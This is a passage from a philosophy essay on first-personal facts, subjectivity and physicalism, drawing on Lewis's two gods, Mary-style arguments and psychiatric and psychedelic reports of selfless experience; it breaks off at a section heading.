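We don't need to add any facts to the world to explain why the scientist's book won't tell Ana who she is. John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own trolley. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he thought, "*I* am making a mess." His new belief explains why he stopped, although he had been making the mess all along.

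Some philosophers doubt that even the belief has to be first-personal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* discusses a model on which François ducks partly because "François ducks" is one of the actions available to him. Stephan Torre objects that François must also believe that this action is one of his *own*. Torre is probably right, but even if people need first-personal beliefs to act, it doesn't follow that there are first-personal facts.

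The same thing happens with time. A professor may know that a meeting starts at noon but sit in her office until she thinks, "It starts *now*." Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, treats such cases and Perry's as the same phenomenon, and says it is natural to think that our thoughts themselves are indexical.

David Lewis gives a purer example. Two gods share a world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every impersonal truth about their world. The manna god therefore knows where the manna god lives, what he throws and what he is thinking. He also knows that neither god knows which of the two he is. But he doesn't know whether *he* lives on the tallest mountain or the coldest, and more impersonal information can't help him because he already has all of it.

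Suppose he finds out and thinks, "I am the manna god." He already knew that the manna god is the manna god, so that isn't what he has learned. List would say that he has become aware of a fact that holds from his standpoint and not from the other god's. On Lewis's own account, he has come to ascribe to himself the property of throwing manna. He already knew that exactly one of the gods had this property, so he hasn't learned anything new about their world. Lewis's account therefore allows that the god was really ignorant of something, even though his knowledge of the world wasn't missing any fact.

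### Testing the third premise

List uses the two gods to support his third premise, that first-personal facts do not supervene on third-personal ones. If we keep the gods' world as it is and move the centre from one mountain to the other, "I am the manna god" changes from true to false while no impersonal fact changes. But physicalists compare whole possible worlds, and moving the centre only changes the position within one of them.

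If such a move were enough to refute supervenience, it would do so in geography too. "Paris is north of here" is true in Marseille and false in Brussels, and travelling from one to the other doesn't change the map. We don't conclude from this that there is more to the layout of Europe than where everything is.

If the gods are instead physical beings, an exact physical duplicate of their world also contains a god who throws manna, and from his standpoint "I am the manna god" is true. In Lipman's notation, @manna god(I am the manna god) holds in both worlds. The thunder god could also state this fact, so it is third-personal. Nothing in the example suggests that such relativised facts could differ between the two worlds.

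That leaves the supposed fact that I am the manna god, period. If reality includes such a fact, the impersonal facts can't determine it, because they don't identify either god as me. So the third premise holds in the conditional form that List offers as an alternative, that *if* there are first-personal facts, they do not supervene on third-personal ones. But the example doesn't show that there are any. Inferring a further fact from what the gods don't know would be the kind of step that physicalists reject in the Mary argument, and List wanted to do without it. His complaint about the simpler argument also applies to his own, because few physicalists will accept the first premise once it is clear that it means facts that hold outright and yet from only one standpoint.

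Builes offers a case in which the difference seems to be in the world. Only two planets exist, Castor and Pollux, and they are exactly alike. You live on one, your exact twin lives on the other, and one planet is about to disappear. There seem to be two possibilities, one where you live and one where you die, and you care very much which is about to happen. Builes insists that these are two ways the world might go, whereas Lewis would treat them as two properties you might ascribe to yourself.

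A physicalist can describe the case without first-personal facts. If it makes a difference to the world which of two exactly similar planets disappears, the outcomes already differ impersonally, since Castor disappears in one and Pollux in the other. If it makes no difference, there is a single outcome with one survivor and one victim, and you are hoping to be the survivor, which puts you in much the same position as Lewis's gods.

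In later work that Builes discusses, Chalmers argues that even a wholly objective world should contain indexical truths that nobody could derive from the objective ones. Builes replies that the objective facts establish only that various people say true things using "I", which is compatible with *my* not existing. But nobody could truly think "I do not exist", so it is unclear what possibility Builes has in mind, unless it is one in which a particular person is missing, which would be an impersonal difference.

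### Indexicals without experience

Ismael and Rovelli (2025), in *A response to Mary*, argue that physicalists should expect first-personal knowledge. They are answering Jackson and don't mention List, but their reply also bears on List's argument. If physicalism is true, knowing something is a physical state of the knower. A computer can tell whether other computers are broken without being broken itself, and Mary can likewise know all about the brains of people who see red without being in the state they are in.

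Ismael and Rovelli illustrate this with robots moving around a room. Each robot's memory records the position of every robot, including itself. When a robot reaches a certain spot, a bulb on its head lights up and stays lit, and they stipulate that the robot then "knows what it is like" to be there. The memories also record which bulbs are lit. Robot Mary can therefore have all the relevant physical facts in her memory before her own bulb lights up.

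This is a weak answer to Jackson. A lit bulb isn't much like knowledge, and calling it knowledge doesn't explain what the human Mary learns. But with one change, the robots make a good reply to List. Suppose a robot's memory contains every robot's position but doesn't mark which position is its own. The robot can't steer to the spot until its engineer adds the marker. The marker changes how the robot uses its information, but doesn't reveal a further fact about the room. The robot's problem resembles that of Lewis's gods, and it arises even if there is nothing it is like to be a robot.

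List could reply that first-personal facts about experience are richer than ordinary indexical facts. He says that "it is currently the year 2024" is indexical but not first-personal. Chalmers also thinks indexical facts are "thin" compared with facts about consciousness. But physicalists could then divide each richer fact in two. When Ana thinks "I am tasting something bitter", she seems to combine the thought that she is Ana with the thought that Ana is tasting something bitter. The first is like "I am the manna god". The second is third-personal, and the Mary and zombie arguments are about whether physical facts fix it. If the richer facts divide this way, List's argument adds nothing to the Mary and zombie arguments on the question of experience.

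He would probably reject the division. DeBrota and List describe a view, roughly Husserl's, on which people arrive at third-personal facts by abstracting from first-personal ones. On that view, we get "Ana is tasting something bitter" by abstracting from what holds from Ana's standpoint, so it can't be an independent ingredient. The view would answer the objection, but physicalists who doubt the first premise have no reason to accept it.

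### Crane's subjective facts

The philosopher Tim Crane accepts that some facts are subjective and remains open to physicalism. According to List, Crane distinguishes "book-learning" facts from facts that people can learn only by having a certain kind of experience or occupying a certain position in the world. Ben and the manna god would both lack knowledge of facts of the second kind. Howell's subjective physicalism is similar, but he denies that the subjectivity he has in mind is a matter of indexicals.

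List replies that anyone who accepts this has conceded "at least a core part" of the case against conventional physicalism. That seems wrong by his own definition of physicalism, since physical facts could determine how coffee tastes even if nobody could learn the taste from a book.

The manna god is a harder case for Crane. If the god learns an ordinary fact about who lives where, and only his way of learning it depends on his position, physicalists can accept it. If he learns a fact that holds from his standpoint but not from the other god's, that fact doesn't supervene on the physical, however Crane classifies it. We can't decide between these two accounts by sorting facts according to how people learn them.

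## Whether one kind of subjectivity explains the other

The taste of Ana's coffee exists for her, and Ben can't fully understand it. These facts seem related. Perhaps Ben doesn't understand the taste because nothing like it has ever existed for him. Or perhaps "the taste exists for Ana" just means that Ana knows about it in a way that nobody else does. Philosophers disagree about which fact explains the other, and a physicalist who explains only one may still have to explain the other.

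Ben's limitation can't be what makes coffee taste of something to Ana, because coffee would taste the same to her if there were no outsiders. So philosophers who put knowledge first appeal instead to Ana's knowledge of her own experience, which is privileged access rather than epistemic subjectivity. The two are easy to confuse because "knowing what it is like" can mean either that Ana is aware of what she is tasting now or that she and Clara both understand that kind of taste.

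### Experience before concepts

One reason to treat experience as more basic is that it seems to come before concepts in life. A baby who burns a hand feels pain long before having any concept of pain. A theory of how people think about pain therefore seems unable to explain why pain hurts. This is in effect Howell's objection to relying on phenomenal concepts.

Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, suggests how experience might give rise to the special knowledge. He asks why nobody can form a concept of a height the way Mary forms her concept of red. A tall man can think "my height", or judge how tall a door looks, but the height itself never becomes part of his thought. If a two-metre door looks one metre tall to him, he will think of one metre, because his thought depends on how the door looks rather than on its actual height. Only experiences seem able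 to become part of our concepts of them. Chalmers infers that we stand in a special relation to our experiences, called acquaintance, which makes concepts and justification possible but is not itself either one.

This account fits Ana, Ben and Clara. Ana can think about the taste by means of the taste itself. Ben has no suitable experience to use. Clara understands Ana's taste because she has one of the same type. Giustina, in *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance*, similarly argues that acquaintance provides a distinct kind of knowledge, which we can't reduce to knowing that something is so. She thinks this best explains the difference between people who have had an experience and people who haven't. Lipman also argues from the nature of experience to a limit on describing it.

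However, the account explains how tasting coffee gives Ana her understanding, but not why Ben couldn't get the same understanding another way. Chalmers also admits that he first identifies acquaintance only as whatever makes these special concepts possible, so acquaintance explains little at that stage.

### Whether phenomenal concepts presuppose a subject

If experience comes first, the phenomenal concept strategy, which traces the explanatory gap to special features of our concepts of experience, faces a problem. In *Physicalism and the Phenomenal-Physical Gap*, Arıcı (2011) argues that the strategy's defenders discuss Mary's experience and the concept she applies to it but overlook Mary herself. There must be someone who has the experience and uses the concept. Arıcı tries to imagine a zombie that has the qualities of experience but no sense of being a subject, and finds this as inconceivable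 as a shadow without an object.

He then presents a dilemma for accounts like Balog's, on which a concept of an experience can contain the experience. Suppose Ana has a sore throat and thinks about the soreness. If she, as the subject, is part of the experience, her concept contains her, and Arıcı finds it unintelligible that someone could use a concept that she is part of. If she is not part of the experience, her concept captures only the soreness, and the strategy leaves a second gap, between Ana as a subject and anything physical.

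The first half of the dilemma is weak. A captain can command a crew she belongs to, and it isn't obvious why concepts should be different. Nor does a concept's user have to be a subject of experience, since a computer uses its files without being one. Arıcı objects that physicalists can't assume from the start that the user is physical, but they can, because they are trying to show that their view is consistent.

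The second half is more serious. One of Chalmers's examples of a truth that seems not to follow from physics is that somebody is conscious at all. The strategy therefore has to deal with the existence of subjects as well as the look of red. It can partly do this, because the isolation of our concepts of experience from physical concepts might also explain why we can't deduce from physics that anyone is conscious. But the strategy takes subjects for granted, so it doesn't explain what makes Ana a subject.

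### Self-knowledge before experience

The opposing view is that the apparent mystery about subjects is a fact about self-knowledge. McGinn, in *Knowledge of Consciousness*, suggests that knowledge of consciousness is the only kind that differs so sharply from person to person. Ana and Clara can know in the same way that seven is prime, but Clara can't know about Ana's present taste in the way that Ana does. A philosopher who wanted to deflate experiential subjectivity could say that the taste's being given to Ana consists only in this difference.

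Many scientific theories of the mind imply something similar. In *Cognitive Phenomenology*, Levine says that theories that treat the mind as a system for processing representations can distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones only by the access that the rest of the system has to them. On Michael Tye's theory, for example, seeing a ripe tomato is conscious partly because the information is available for reasoning and report, so the person who sees it can use it to plan dinner. Levine thinks this leaves something out. He holds that experience itself is our evidence that conscious states exist for a subject, and that no analysis of the phrase "what it is like for the subject" could take that evidence away.

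Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues more directly that awareness makes an experience someone's. He borrows Keith Frankish's example of an imaginary being who has experiences but no awareness of them. She couldn't report her pains, remember them or care about them, and Shabasson asks what would make them hers. He doubts that their occurring inside her skull would be enough, since they would bother her no more than pains in somebody else's.

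Shabasson supports this with a choice between two anaesthetics. One prevents pain, while the other allows pain but prevents the patient from being aware of it. He thinks the choice would make no difference to the patient. If being aware of a pain means feeling it, he is right, but then it is hard to see in what sense the second drug allows pain. If it means believing that one is in pain, most people would strongly prefer the first drug, because the second would leave them in agony even though they wouldn't believe they were. The example therefore supports the view that a pain must be felt to belong to someone, but not the view that knowledge of a pain makes it belong to someone.

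Rosenthal argues that conceptual thought is necessary for experience, using an example about wine that Shani (2014) reports in *Knowing How it Feels*. People who learn new concepts for the tastes of wines begin to notice finer differences. With fewer concepts their experiences would be duller, and Rosenthal concludes that with no higher-order thoughts they would have no experiences at all. Shani replies that the connoisseur refines experiences she was already having. Someone who has never heard of tannins still tastes the wine, and we can't infer what would happen without any concepts from what happens when we add some.

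Shani also mentions the vivid experiences of children and of people who meditate until all thought stops. The meditators are weaker evidence than he suggests, because they might still have unconscious higher-order thoughts. But his more modest proposal is attractive. He thinks that knowledge enriches experience without creating it, and that a sense of owning one's experiences may depend on being able to represent them.

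### Having an experience and knowing it

Some philosophers reject the question of which kind of subjectivity explains the other because they think having an experience already involves a kind of knowledge. Chalmers, as quoted by Shabasson, says "there is something intrinsically epistemic about experience". He thinks we can't conceive of someone who has a red experience but no epistemic contact with it. In his 2003 paper, Chalmers adds that acquaintance need not be anything more than having the experience. If it isn't, neither explains the other, because they are not two separate things.

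But acquaintance in this sense requires very little. Chalmers finds it plausible that people can have an experience, and so be acquainted with it, without any concept of it or belief about it. He had also claimed that acquaintance can make our judgements about experience certain, which Bayne denies in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*. Even if Bayne is right, experience and acquaintance could still be inseparable, since being acquainted with an experience doesn't require making a judgement about it. But that wouldn't settle whether Ben could understand the taste without having it.

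Shabasson agrees that we can't make sense of an experience without awareness of it, but he thinks we can't make sense of the two together either. He first supposes that our awareness of our experiences could be wrong. He imagines a chamber with two settings. The first keeps its occupant in agony for ten minutes but makes the agony seem to her like intense pleasure. The second gives her pleasure that seems to her like agony. Shabasson expects that anyone would choose the first. He infers that only how our experiences seem matters to us, so the experiences themselves play no role. But if we leave them out of the account, our awareness has nothing to be about.

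The example depends on what "presents" means. If the occupant really feels pleasure for ten minutes, it is hard to see why we should say she is in agony. If she is in agony and only believes she is enjoying herself, the first setting would be a terrible choice, even if she recommended it afterwards.

Shabasson then supposes that our awareness could not be wrong. People would then always know that their experiences are experiences, so he thinks any definition of "experience" would have to mention this knowledge. But nobody can know that something is an experience unless it is one. He compares this to defining a cow as something that Prince Charles knows to be a cow. To check whether an animal met this definition, we would first have to find out whether it was a cow.

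That would be a bad definition, but a definition doesn't have to include every essential feature of a thing. Every triangle necessarily belongs to the set of triangles. A definition that said so would be circular, and it doesn't need to say so, because having three straight sides already guarantees it. Similarly, the other essential features of an experience might guarantee that its subject is aware of it. Shabasson says that if we left this knowledge out of the definition, someone could have an experience without knowing it. That doesn't follow if the remaining features guarantee the knowledge, so he hasn't shown that having an experience and knowing it are incompatible.

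### Two test cases

We can test whether the two kinds of subjectivity are independent by looking for one without the other. A hungry newborn seems a promising case, since it presumably feels hunger but has no concept of hunger or of itself. Arıcı argues that wherever something genuinely perceives, there is a subject, and that a subject doesn't need a sense of "I". If so, experiential subjectivity doesn't require conceptual self-knowledge. A defender of Rosenthal could answer that newborns have very simple concepts, or that their experience is dull, and we can't settle the matter by asking them. But a creature that feels things without thinking about its feelings is at least a coherent idea.

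The newborn's hunger is experientially subjective, and facts about it are also epistemically subjective if a creature incapable of hunger couldn't fully understand it. That holds even if the newborn doesn't understand its own hunger, because epistemic subjectivity concerns what anyone could understand about the hunger.

The other case is a robot that has no experience but marks its own position on its map of a warehouse. A second robot can copy the whole map, but if it treats the marker as its own position, it will probably hit a shelf. So a system can have information that no other system can use in the same way, even though it experiences nothing. Shani says that expecting such self-access to create feeling is like a blind person hoping to gain sight by staring into a mirror.

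The comparison is fair for a simple robot, though it won't persuade someone who thinks much richer access would be enough for consciousness. A supporter of Tye's theory, for instance, could say that the robot lacks the right kind of perceptions. The case counts only against the claim that a first-person use for information is enough by itself to make a system a subject.

The robot has no epistemic subjectivity either. Its engineer can't use the marker to find her own way, but she fully understands what it does without needing to be able to enter the robot's state. Chalmers similarly contrasts the belief "I am here", which is almost trivially true for whoever has it, with Mary's belief about the red she is seeing, which rules out all the possibilities in which she isn't seeing red. What Ben lacks is more like Mary's belief than like the robot's marker.

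Neither case separates the two kinds of subjectivity. Epistemic subjectivity requires subjects by definition, because it is a feature of facts about experience, and every experience has a subject. It is much less clear whether the existence of subjects guarantees that there are facts outsiders can't fully understand.

### Whether a fact can dictate how it must be known

McGinn thinks many philosophers start with a fact about what an experience is like and infer, without noticing that they are doing so, that people can grasp this fact only by having the experience. The inference goes from a claim about what exists to a claim about knowledge, so we need a reason to accept it.

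McGinn thinks that if humans can't think of experience in any other way, the limit could come from either the nature of experience or the way humans form concepts. The difficulty would look the same to us in either case, so a blind scientist's inability to understand colour experience is weak evidence about colour experience itself. A blind member of another species, with different powers of thought, might have no trouble understanding it.

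We can already describe experiences in ways that don't depend on having them, such as by their causes and effects, the brain states that accompany them, and the mathematical relations between them that psychologists measure. McGinn suggests that other beings might extend such structural descriptions until they captured everything about what an experience is like. He also allows that no being might be able to form the right conception. But he insists that reality can't be relative to a point of view, and infers that experience must have a nature open to any point of view.

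This inference is invalid. If only coffee drinkers could understand how coffee tastes, that would not make the taste itself relative to anyone's point of view. Ana would taste the same thing no matter who could understand it. An example from logic, usually credited to Frederic Fitch, also shows that the content of a fact can limit who can know it. Suppose it is a fact that the number of grains in a sugar bowl was even and nobody ever knows it was. Nobody could know this whole fact, because knowing that the number was even would make it false that nobody ever knows it.

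Fitch's example doesn't refute McGinn, because McGinn is concerned with understanding, and anyone can understand the sentence about the sugar. But McGinn needs an argument that understanding works differently from knowledge, and saying that facts are just facts doesn't provide one. Howell relies on being unable to conceive how anyone could understand red fully without seeing it, and McGinn would say that this reveals only the limits of Howell's concepts. So we don't know whether the existence of a subject guarantees that outsiders will be unable to understand something. Ana's taste might exist only for her even though some very different mind could understand it completely.

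If McGinn is right, physicalists need not worry that the facts themselves are subjective. But he also thinks our present conception of experience is so limited that we don't know what consciousness is, even in our own case. That would make it hard for anyone to be confident that it is physical.

### What each order means for physicalism

If experience comes first, physicalists should begin by explaining how a brain comes to be a subject. In a passage that Arıcı quotes, Levine calls the explanatory gap about the qualities of experience "a symptom of the subjectivity of consciousness". A physical account of acquaintance could explain why a taste is present to Ana, and then also why she can think about it in a way that Ben can't.

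Shani thinks physicalists who put experience first face a more serious problem. He argues that information passing between unfeeling states never adds up to feeling, so these physicalists must accept that feeling emerges from certain arrangements of matter with no explanation. He prefers panpsychism, the view that experience exists in some form at every level of nature. Type-B physicalists would reply that pain is a brain process, so it doesn't emerge from one. Panpsychists have to explain how countless tiny experiences combine into Ana's. Shani acknowledges this problem but doesn't try to solve it in that paper.

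Physicalists would have an easier task if self-knowledge explained experiential subjectivity. Physical systems plainly have access to information, and an account of the right sort of access would also explain what it is for an experience to be given to someone. But physicalists would still need a separate explanation of Ben's limitation, since Ana's access to her own states doesn't explain why other people can't understand that kind of state. They would also have to say, without appealing to experience, what Ana's access has that the warehouse robot's lacks.

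If having an experience and being aware of it are inseparable, physicalists can't explain the experience first and add the awareness later. They need a single physical process that amounts to both. Williford, who thinks each episode of consciousness is acquainted with itself, believes there is one. *Natural Acquaintance* instead adapts higher-order theories, and claims only to approximate acquaintance. Shabasson recommends that physicalists give up belief in experience but keep sensory states, which can occur whether or not anyone is aware of them. Scientists could then study the state and the awareness of it separately. This would make the order of explanation clear, but only by denying that there is anything it is like for Ana to taste her coffee.

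## Evidence from thought insertion, depersonalisation and reports of selfless states

Some psychiatric patients, drug users and meditators describe conscious states that did not feel like theirs, or like anyone's. If they are right, Zahavi and Kriegel are wrong to claim that every experience has for-me-ness. But their reports would also be good evidence that for-me-ness exists, since they would have noticed its absence.

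Billon and Kriegel, in *Jaspers’ Dilemma*, set out the argument against universality roughly as follows:

1. Some patients report mental states that do not feel like their own.
2. We can make sense of these reports only if the states are conscious but lack for-me-ness.
3. We should make sense of the reports.
4. So some conscious states lack for-me-ness.

The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers believed that people experience every mental event as their own. Some of his patients told him otherwise, and he concluded that nobody could understand what they were saying. Billon and Kriegel find that conclusion implausible when the patients otherwise reason normally. They want to defend the claim that people experience every mental event as their own, so they question whether the patients' experiences are exceptions to it.

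### Thought insertion

People with thought insertion say that some of the thoughts in their minds are not their own, and they usually say whose they are. One patient said that thoughts like "Kill God" came "from this chap, Chris". Patients deny speaking metaphorically. About a fifth of people with schizophrenia have such thoughts at some time, according to *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?* (Billon, 2011). The thoughts come sporadically, sometimes while the person is otherwise functioning normally.

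The usual explanation is that these patients have lost their sense of agency. Shaun Gallagher, and George Graham and Lynn Stephens, hold that people normally feel that they are doing their own thinking, much as they feel that they are moving their own arms. A patient who lacks this feeling about a thought attributes it to someone else, while still experiencing it. The idea owes much to the psychologist Chris Frith, who proposed that the brain predicts the results of a movement and compares the prediction with what happens. When the two don't match, the movement seems to have an outside cause. Frith extended this account to thinking, which he treated as a kind of action.

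Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) counts against the view that losing the sense of agency is enough for thought insertion. People with OCD have thoughts that they try to resist and cannot stop. A loving mother, for example, may keep thinking that she should kill her child. She has no sense of controlling the thought, but she accepts that it is hers. Her case also counts against the proposal that patients disown thoughts because they don't endorse them, since she rejects the thought completely and still doesn't attribute it to anyone else. Some people with schizophrenia have both intrusive and inserted thoughts, and can tell them apart.

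Graham and Stephens answer that inserted thoughts seem alien because they conflict with the patient's self-image, whereas obsessional thoughts fit it. Billon replies that they have the order wrong. About 90% of people have had intrusive thoughts with much the same content as obsessional ones, and easily dismiss them. People with OCD fear that a thought reveals something terrible about them because they already take it to be theirs. When they recover, they still have the thoughts and regard them as their own, but no longer believe the thoughts reflect their personality.

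So a lost sense of agency can't be the whole explanation, but the missing element needn't be for-me-ness. Howell and Thompson point out that a delusion may require both an odd experience and an unusual way of drawing conclusions from it. People with OCD and people with thought insertion could both lack a sense of agency, with only the second group concluding that the thought belongs to someone else. They compare this with Capgras syndrome, in which people believe that impostors have replaced their relatives. People with Capgras probably lack an emotional response to familiar faces. That response helps someone recognise a brother, but it doesn't represent him as a brother. Whatever is missing in thought insertion might similarly help people recognise their thoughts as their own without representing the self.

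Billon and Kriegel suggest that an inserted thought might have everything an ordinary thought has, plus a feeling of alienness.

Billon's own explanation is that inserted thoughts are not phenomenally conscious, although patients are aware of them. Suppose a neuroscientist has put a device in your brain that detects your unconscious attitudes and expresses them in an inner voice. When you meet someone you unconsciously hate, you hear the voice say that you hate him. The hatred is yours, but you only hear about it, so it feels like someone else's. Billon thinks patients are aware of inserted thoughts in a similarly indirect way, which would explain why they often compare the thoughts to voices or to pictures flashed on a screen. Howell and Thompson cite the remark about the screen as evidence against this account, presumably because a picture flashed in someone's mind sounds like a conscious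 experience. But the patient might be conscious of the picture without the thought itself being conscious, so the remark fits either view.

### What remains in an inserted thought

Zahavi and Kriegel don't need to decide between these explanations, because they claim only that an inserted thought keeps its for-me-ness, whatever else it has lost or gained. The patient finds the thought in their own stream of consciousness and is aware of it in a way that nobody else is. This is why the patient complains, since they would have no reason to complain about a thought that occurred only in Chris's head.

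Billon considers this uncharitable, because it means that patients who say a thought isn't theirs should have said that it is. Henriksen and Parnas (2019), in *Experiences without for-me-ness?*, reply that we can take patients seriously without taking them literally. They describe a man who said he had long felt depressed but, when asked what he meant, turned out to be worn out by constantly wondering why people say hello and why they shake hands with the right hand. A patient who says "this thought is not mine" may likewise not mean what a philosopher would mean by it. This warning is sensible, but it applies equally to patients who say that a thought is "in my mind", which Zahavi and Kriegel take as a sign that for-me-ness is still there.

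More seriously, Zahavi and Kriegel's claim may be too weak for any report to test. If an experience has for-me-ness whenever someone is aware of it in a way that others are not, then anyone who reports their own experience shows that it had for-me-ness, and no patient could describe a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that whether there are exceptions depends largely on how robustly we interpret the notion. Thought insertion may well be an exception to the stronger claim that people always experience their thoughts as their own, but it is not an exception to the modest claim that each experience is part of what it is like to be its subject.

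There is a similar dispute about bodily sensations. A patient known as FB believed that her hand was her niece's, but she could feel touches on it. Caleb Liang and Timothy Lane conclude that she represented some of her conscious sensations as someone else's, and that Rosenthal's theory of consciousness is therefore false. But FB said that she felt touch in someone else's hand, which is different from saying that someone else felt it. People who tap the ground with a cane can feel the contact at its tip without concluding that the cane feels it.

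### Depersonalisation

Depersonalisation is a better test, because people who have it are not deluded. Billon reports in *What Is It Like to Lack Mineness?* that it affects around 2% of the population. People with severe depersonalisation feel detached from their bodies, thoughts and actions. They typically say it is *as if* these were not theirs, while knowing that they are. One said that when part of her body hurt, it felt as if the pain were somebody else's. Studies have found that their reasoning is normal, so Jaspers's claim that such reports are unintelligible is hard to defend in their case.

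A lack of agency or endorsement also can't explain why a pain feels alien to a depersonalised person. If someone treads on Ana's foot, she doesn't feel that she is producing the pain, and she doesn't endorse it, yet it doesn't normally feel alien to her. The proposal that depersonalisation adds a feeling of alienness fits less well too, because many patients complain that something has gone. One patient said that there was "literally no more experience of 'me' at all".

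Billon concludes that these people lack mineness, a feature that marks experiences as one's own. He is inclined to identify it with for-me-ness. If pains and emotions lost this feature, they would seem alien or absent. If bodily sensations lost it, the body would seem to belong to someone else, and if intentions lost it, actions would seem automatic. If all experiences lost it, people might feel that they didn't exist. Billon thinks a single syndrome calls for a single explanation. He also thinks patients who miss mineness show that it was there before, even though hardly anyone notices it.

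People with depersonalisation may instead lack ordinary emotional feeling. Emotional numbness is common in the condition, and one woman said that kissing her husband was like kissing a table. The psychiatrists Mauricio Sierra and Anthony David propose that frontal regions of the brain suppress activity in the amygdala and other structures involved in emotion. Perceptions and thoughts would then lose their emotional colour, which might explain many of the symptoms without appealing to a special mark of ownership. Knappik (2022) also criticises explanations that appeal to changes in a global feature of consciousness such as mineness.

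Billon allows that mineness might consist of something simpler. The French philosopher Ludovic Dugas, who introduced "depersonalisation" as a clinical term in the 1890s, traced the sense of self to emotional capacities. If Dugas was right, Billon's view is close to that of Howell and Thompson, who explain much of the sense of self by emotion, agency and background bodily feeling. Billon would still disagree with them about whether these add up to a feature that all ordinary experiences share.

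Depersonalisation is also a problem for Zahavi and Kriegel's argument that for-me-ness explains why people can report their experiences so easily. Billon observes that depersonalised people seem to know their current mental states as easily as anyone else. If they lack for-me-ness, it can't be what makes such knowledge easy, and if they still have it, their sense of loss is no evidence that for-me-ness exists.

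Billon thinks universality might still hold even if depersonalised people lack for-me-ness, because their experiences may have faded to the same extent. One patient said everything in vision was "dead", and another compared himself to a zombie. Billon and Kriegel suggest that some of the states these people disown may not be phenomenally conscious at all. This suggestion would preserve the principle that conscious states have for-me-ness, but it is hard to apply to pain. One patient said her pain "did not reach the soul" and that she didn't know whether she was suffering, but she also said it was painful.

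A patient known as DP had a much narrower problem. During a long flight his heart raced, he struggled to breathe and he feared he would suffocate. Afterwards he saw objects normally but needed a "second step" to realise that he was the one seeing them. His awareness of his own body and actions was unaffected. Roland Zahn and his colleagues found reduced metabolism in several areas of his brain, including the right inferior temporal region. Lane argues that before the second step, DP's experience was conscious but felt like nobody's.

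Zahavi and Kriegel reply that self-consciousness varies in intensity, being strong in someone humiliated by mocking friends and weak in someone absorbed in a film. DP's was near the weak end, but he was still aware of his experience in a way that nobody else was. Henriksen and Parnas add that Zahn's group concluded only that the quality of DP's sense of ownership had changed, though the title of the group's paper calls it a loss. The case suggests that a person can see something without immediately recognising that they are the one seeing it. It doesn't show that DP's experience existed for nobody, and it would be unwise to base a general theory on one patient.

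### Cotard's delusion

People with Cotard's delusion may deny that they have organs, that they think, or that they are alive. Some deny that they exist. *Making Sense of the Cotard Syndrome*, by Billon, cites a survey of a hundred cases in which 69% did so. Billon thinks these people have much the same experiences as depersonalised people but take them at face value. So they say "I do not exist", whereas depersonalised people say "It is as if I did not exist".

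Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead start instead from the resemblance between Cotard and Capgras syndromes. On their account, people with either delusion stop responding emotionally to familiar faces. They conclude that impostors have replaced their relatives if they look for causes outside themselves, or that they are dead if they look for causes within. Other researchers propose a wider loss of emotional response, caused by a disconnection between the cortex and the limbic system. Billon notes that brain imaging doesn't clearly support this, and doubts that emotional loss could make people deny that they exist, rather than just that they are alive.

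His account deals better with that denial, but the denial is poor evidence about experience. The person making it does exist, so their judgement is mistaken, and perhaps something has also gone wrong with how things feel to them. Reports from depersonalised people are better evidence because these people feel unreal without believing that they are.

### Ego dissolution

Some psychedelic drugs can cause ego dissolution, in which people report losing their sense of self or of any boundary between themselves and the world. Coseru quotes Sean, a volunteer in the psychiatrist Rick Strassman's research on the drug DMT. Sean described seeing a bright light that consumed him until he was "devoid of self, of thought, of time, of space".

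In a 2016 study by Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues, twenty volunteers had brain scans after an injection of LSD and, on a separate day, after a placebo. They also rated how far they had experienced ego dissolution. Among the fifteen whose scans were usable for this analysis, higher ratings went with a larger drop in coordinated activity between the parahippocampus and the retrosplenial cortex, two regions involved in memory and spatial orientation. The sample was small, and the ratings don't show exactly what each person lost, since someone who no longer knows where their body ends may give the same rating as someone with no sense of self.

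Millière (2019), in *Self in Mind*, argues that people can be aware of themselves in three ways, by thinking about themselves, feeling sensations in their bodies, and perceiving things from a particular place. At least one of these is nearly always present in ordinary life, but he finds no good argument that every experience must include one. He treats whether any actual state lacks all three as a separate question. In an earlier article, he quoted a drug user who wrote, "There existed no one, not even me," and suggested that ego dissolution might remove the first-personal aspect of experience altogether.

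Sean's report illustrates why the question is difficult. He says he saw the light directly in front of him, so he was initially aware of himself as being somewhere. Only the later part of his experience, when there was no inside or outside, could have lacked all three kinds of self-awareness.

Chris Letheby thinks that experiences with DMT and the related drug 5-MeO-DMT are clearer counterexamples to universality than thought insertion or depersonalisation. People describe these experiences as completely selfless, in much the same terms that Billon and Kriegel accept as evidence of selflessness in patients. But Billon and Kriegel can't plausibly add that these states are unconscious, as they do for some of the patients' states, because there is obviously something it is like to see a blinding light and be filled with ecstasy. Letheby's argument is strong against Billon and Kriegel but weaker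 against Henriksen and Parnas, who say that even these experiences appear to the person having them in a way that they don't appear to others. Their reply uses the modest notion of for-me-ness, which no report could refute.

### Pure awareness in meditation

Some meditators describe a state of pure awareness, in which they are awake but have few or no thoughts and perceptions. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks this may be the simplest kind of conscious experience. In 2021 he and Alex Gamma published an online survey in which meditators answered 92 questions about such experiences on a scale. Of the 3,627 responses, 1,403 were usable. Statistical analysis grouped the answers into twelve factors that together accounted for 44% of the variation. One factor combined emptiness with what Metzinger and Gamma called "non-egoic self-awareness", and others concerned peace, wakefulness and the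 sense of being a witness.

The survey shows that many meditators recognise descriptions of this kind and that their answers form patterns. But the participants were self-selected, and most were regular meditators who may have learned from their teachers how to describe these states. An analysis of which answers go together also can't determine whether the experiences had a subject. The term "non-egoic self-awareness" is ambiguous too. Zahavi could apply it to for-me-ness, because he thinks experience is aware of itself without presenting an ego.

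Individual reports are ambiguous in the same way. One practitioner of mindfulness told Metzinger that the "I" who had experienced, chosen and thought no longer existed, but also said, "I had become the unfolding of that experience." A practitioner of transcendental meditation found pure consciousness and recognised it as the essence of his own self. Coseru notes that both meditated in traditions that teach consciousness is ultimately undivided, so it is unclear how much they were reporting and how much they were interpreting.

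### Remembering a state without a self

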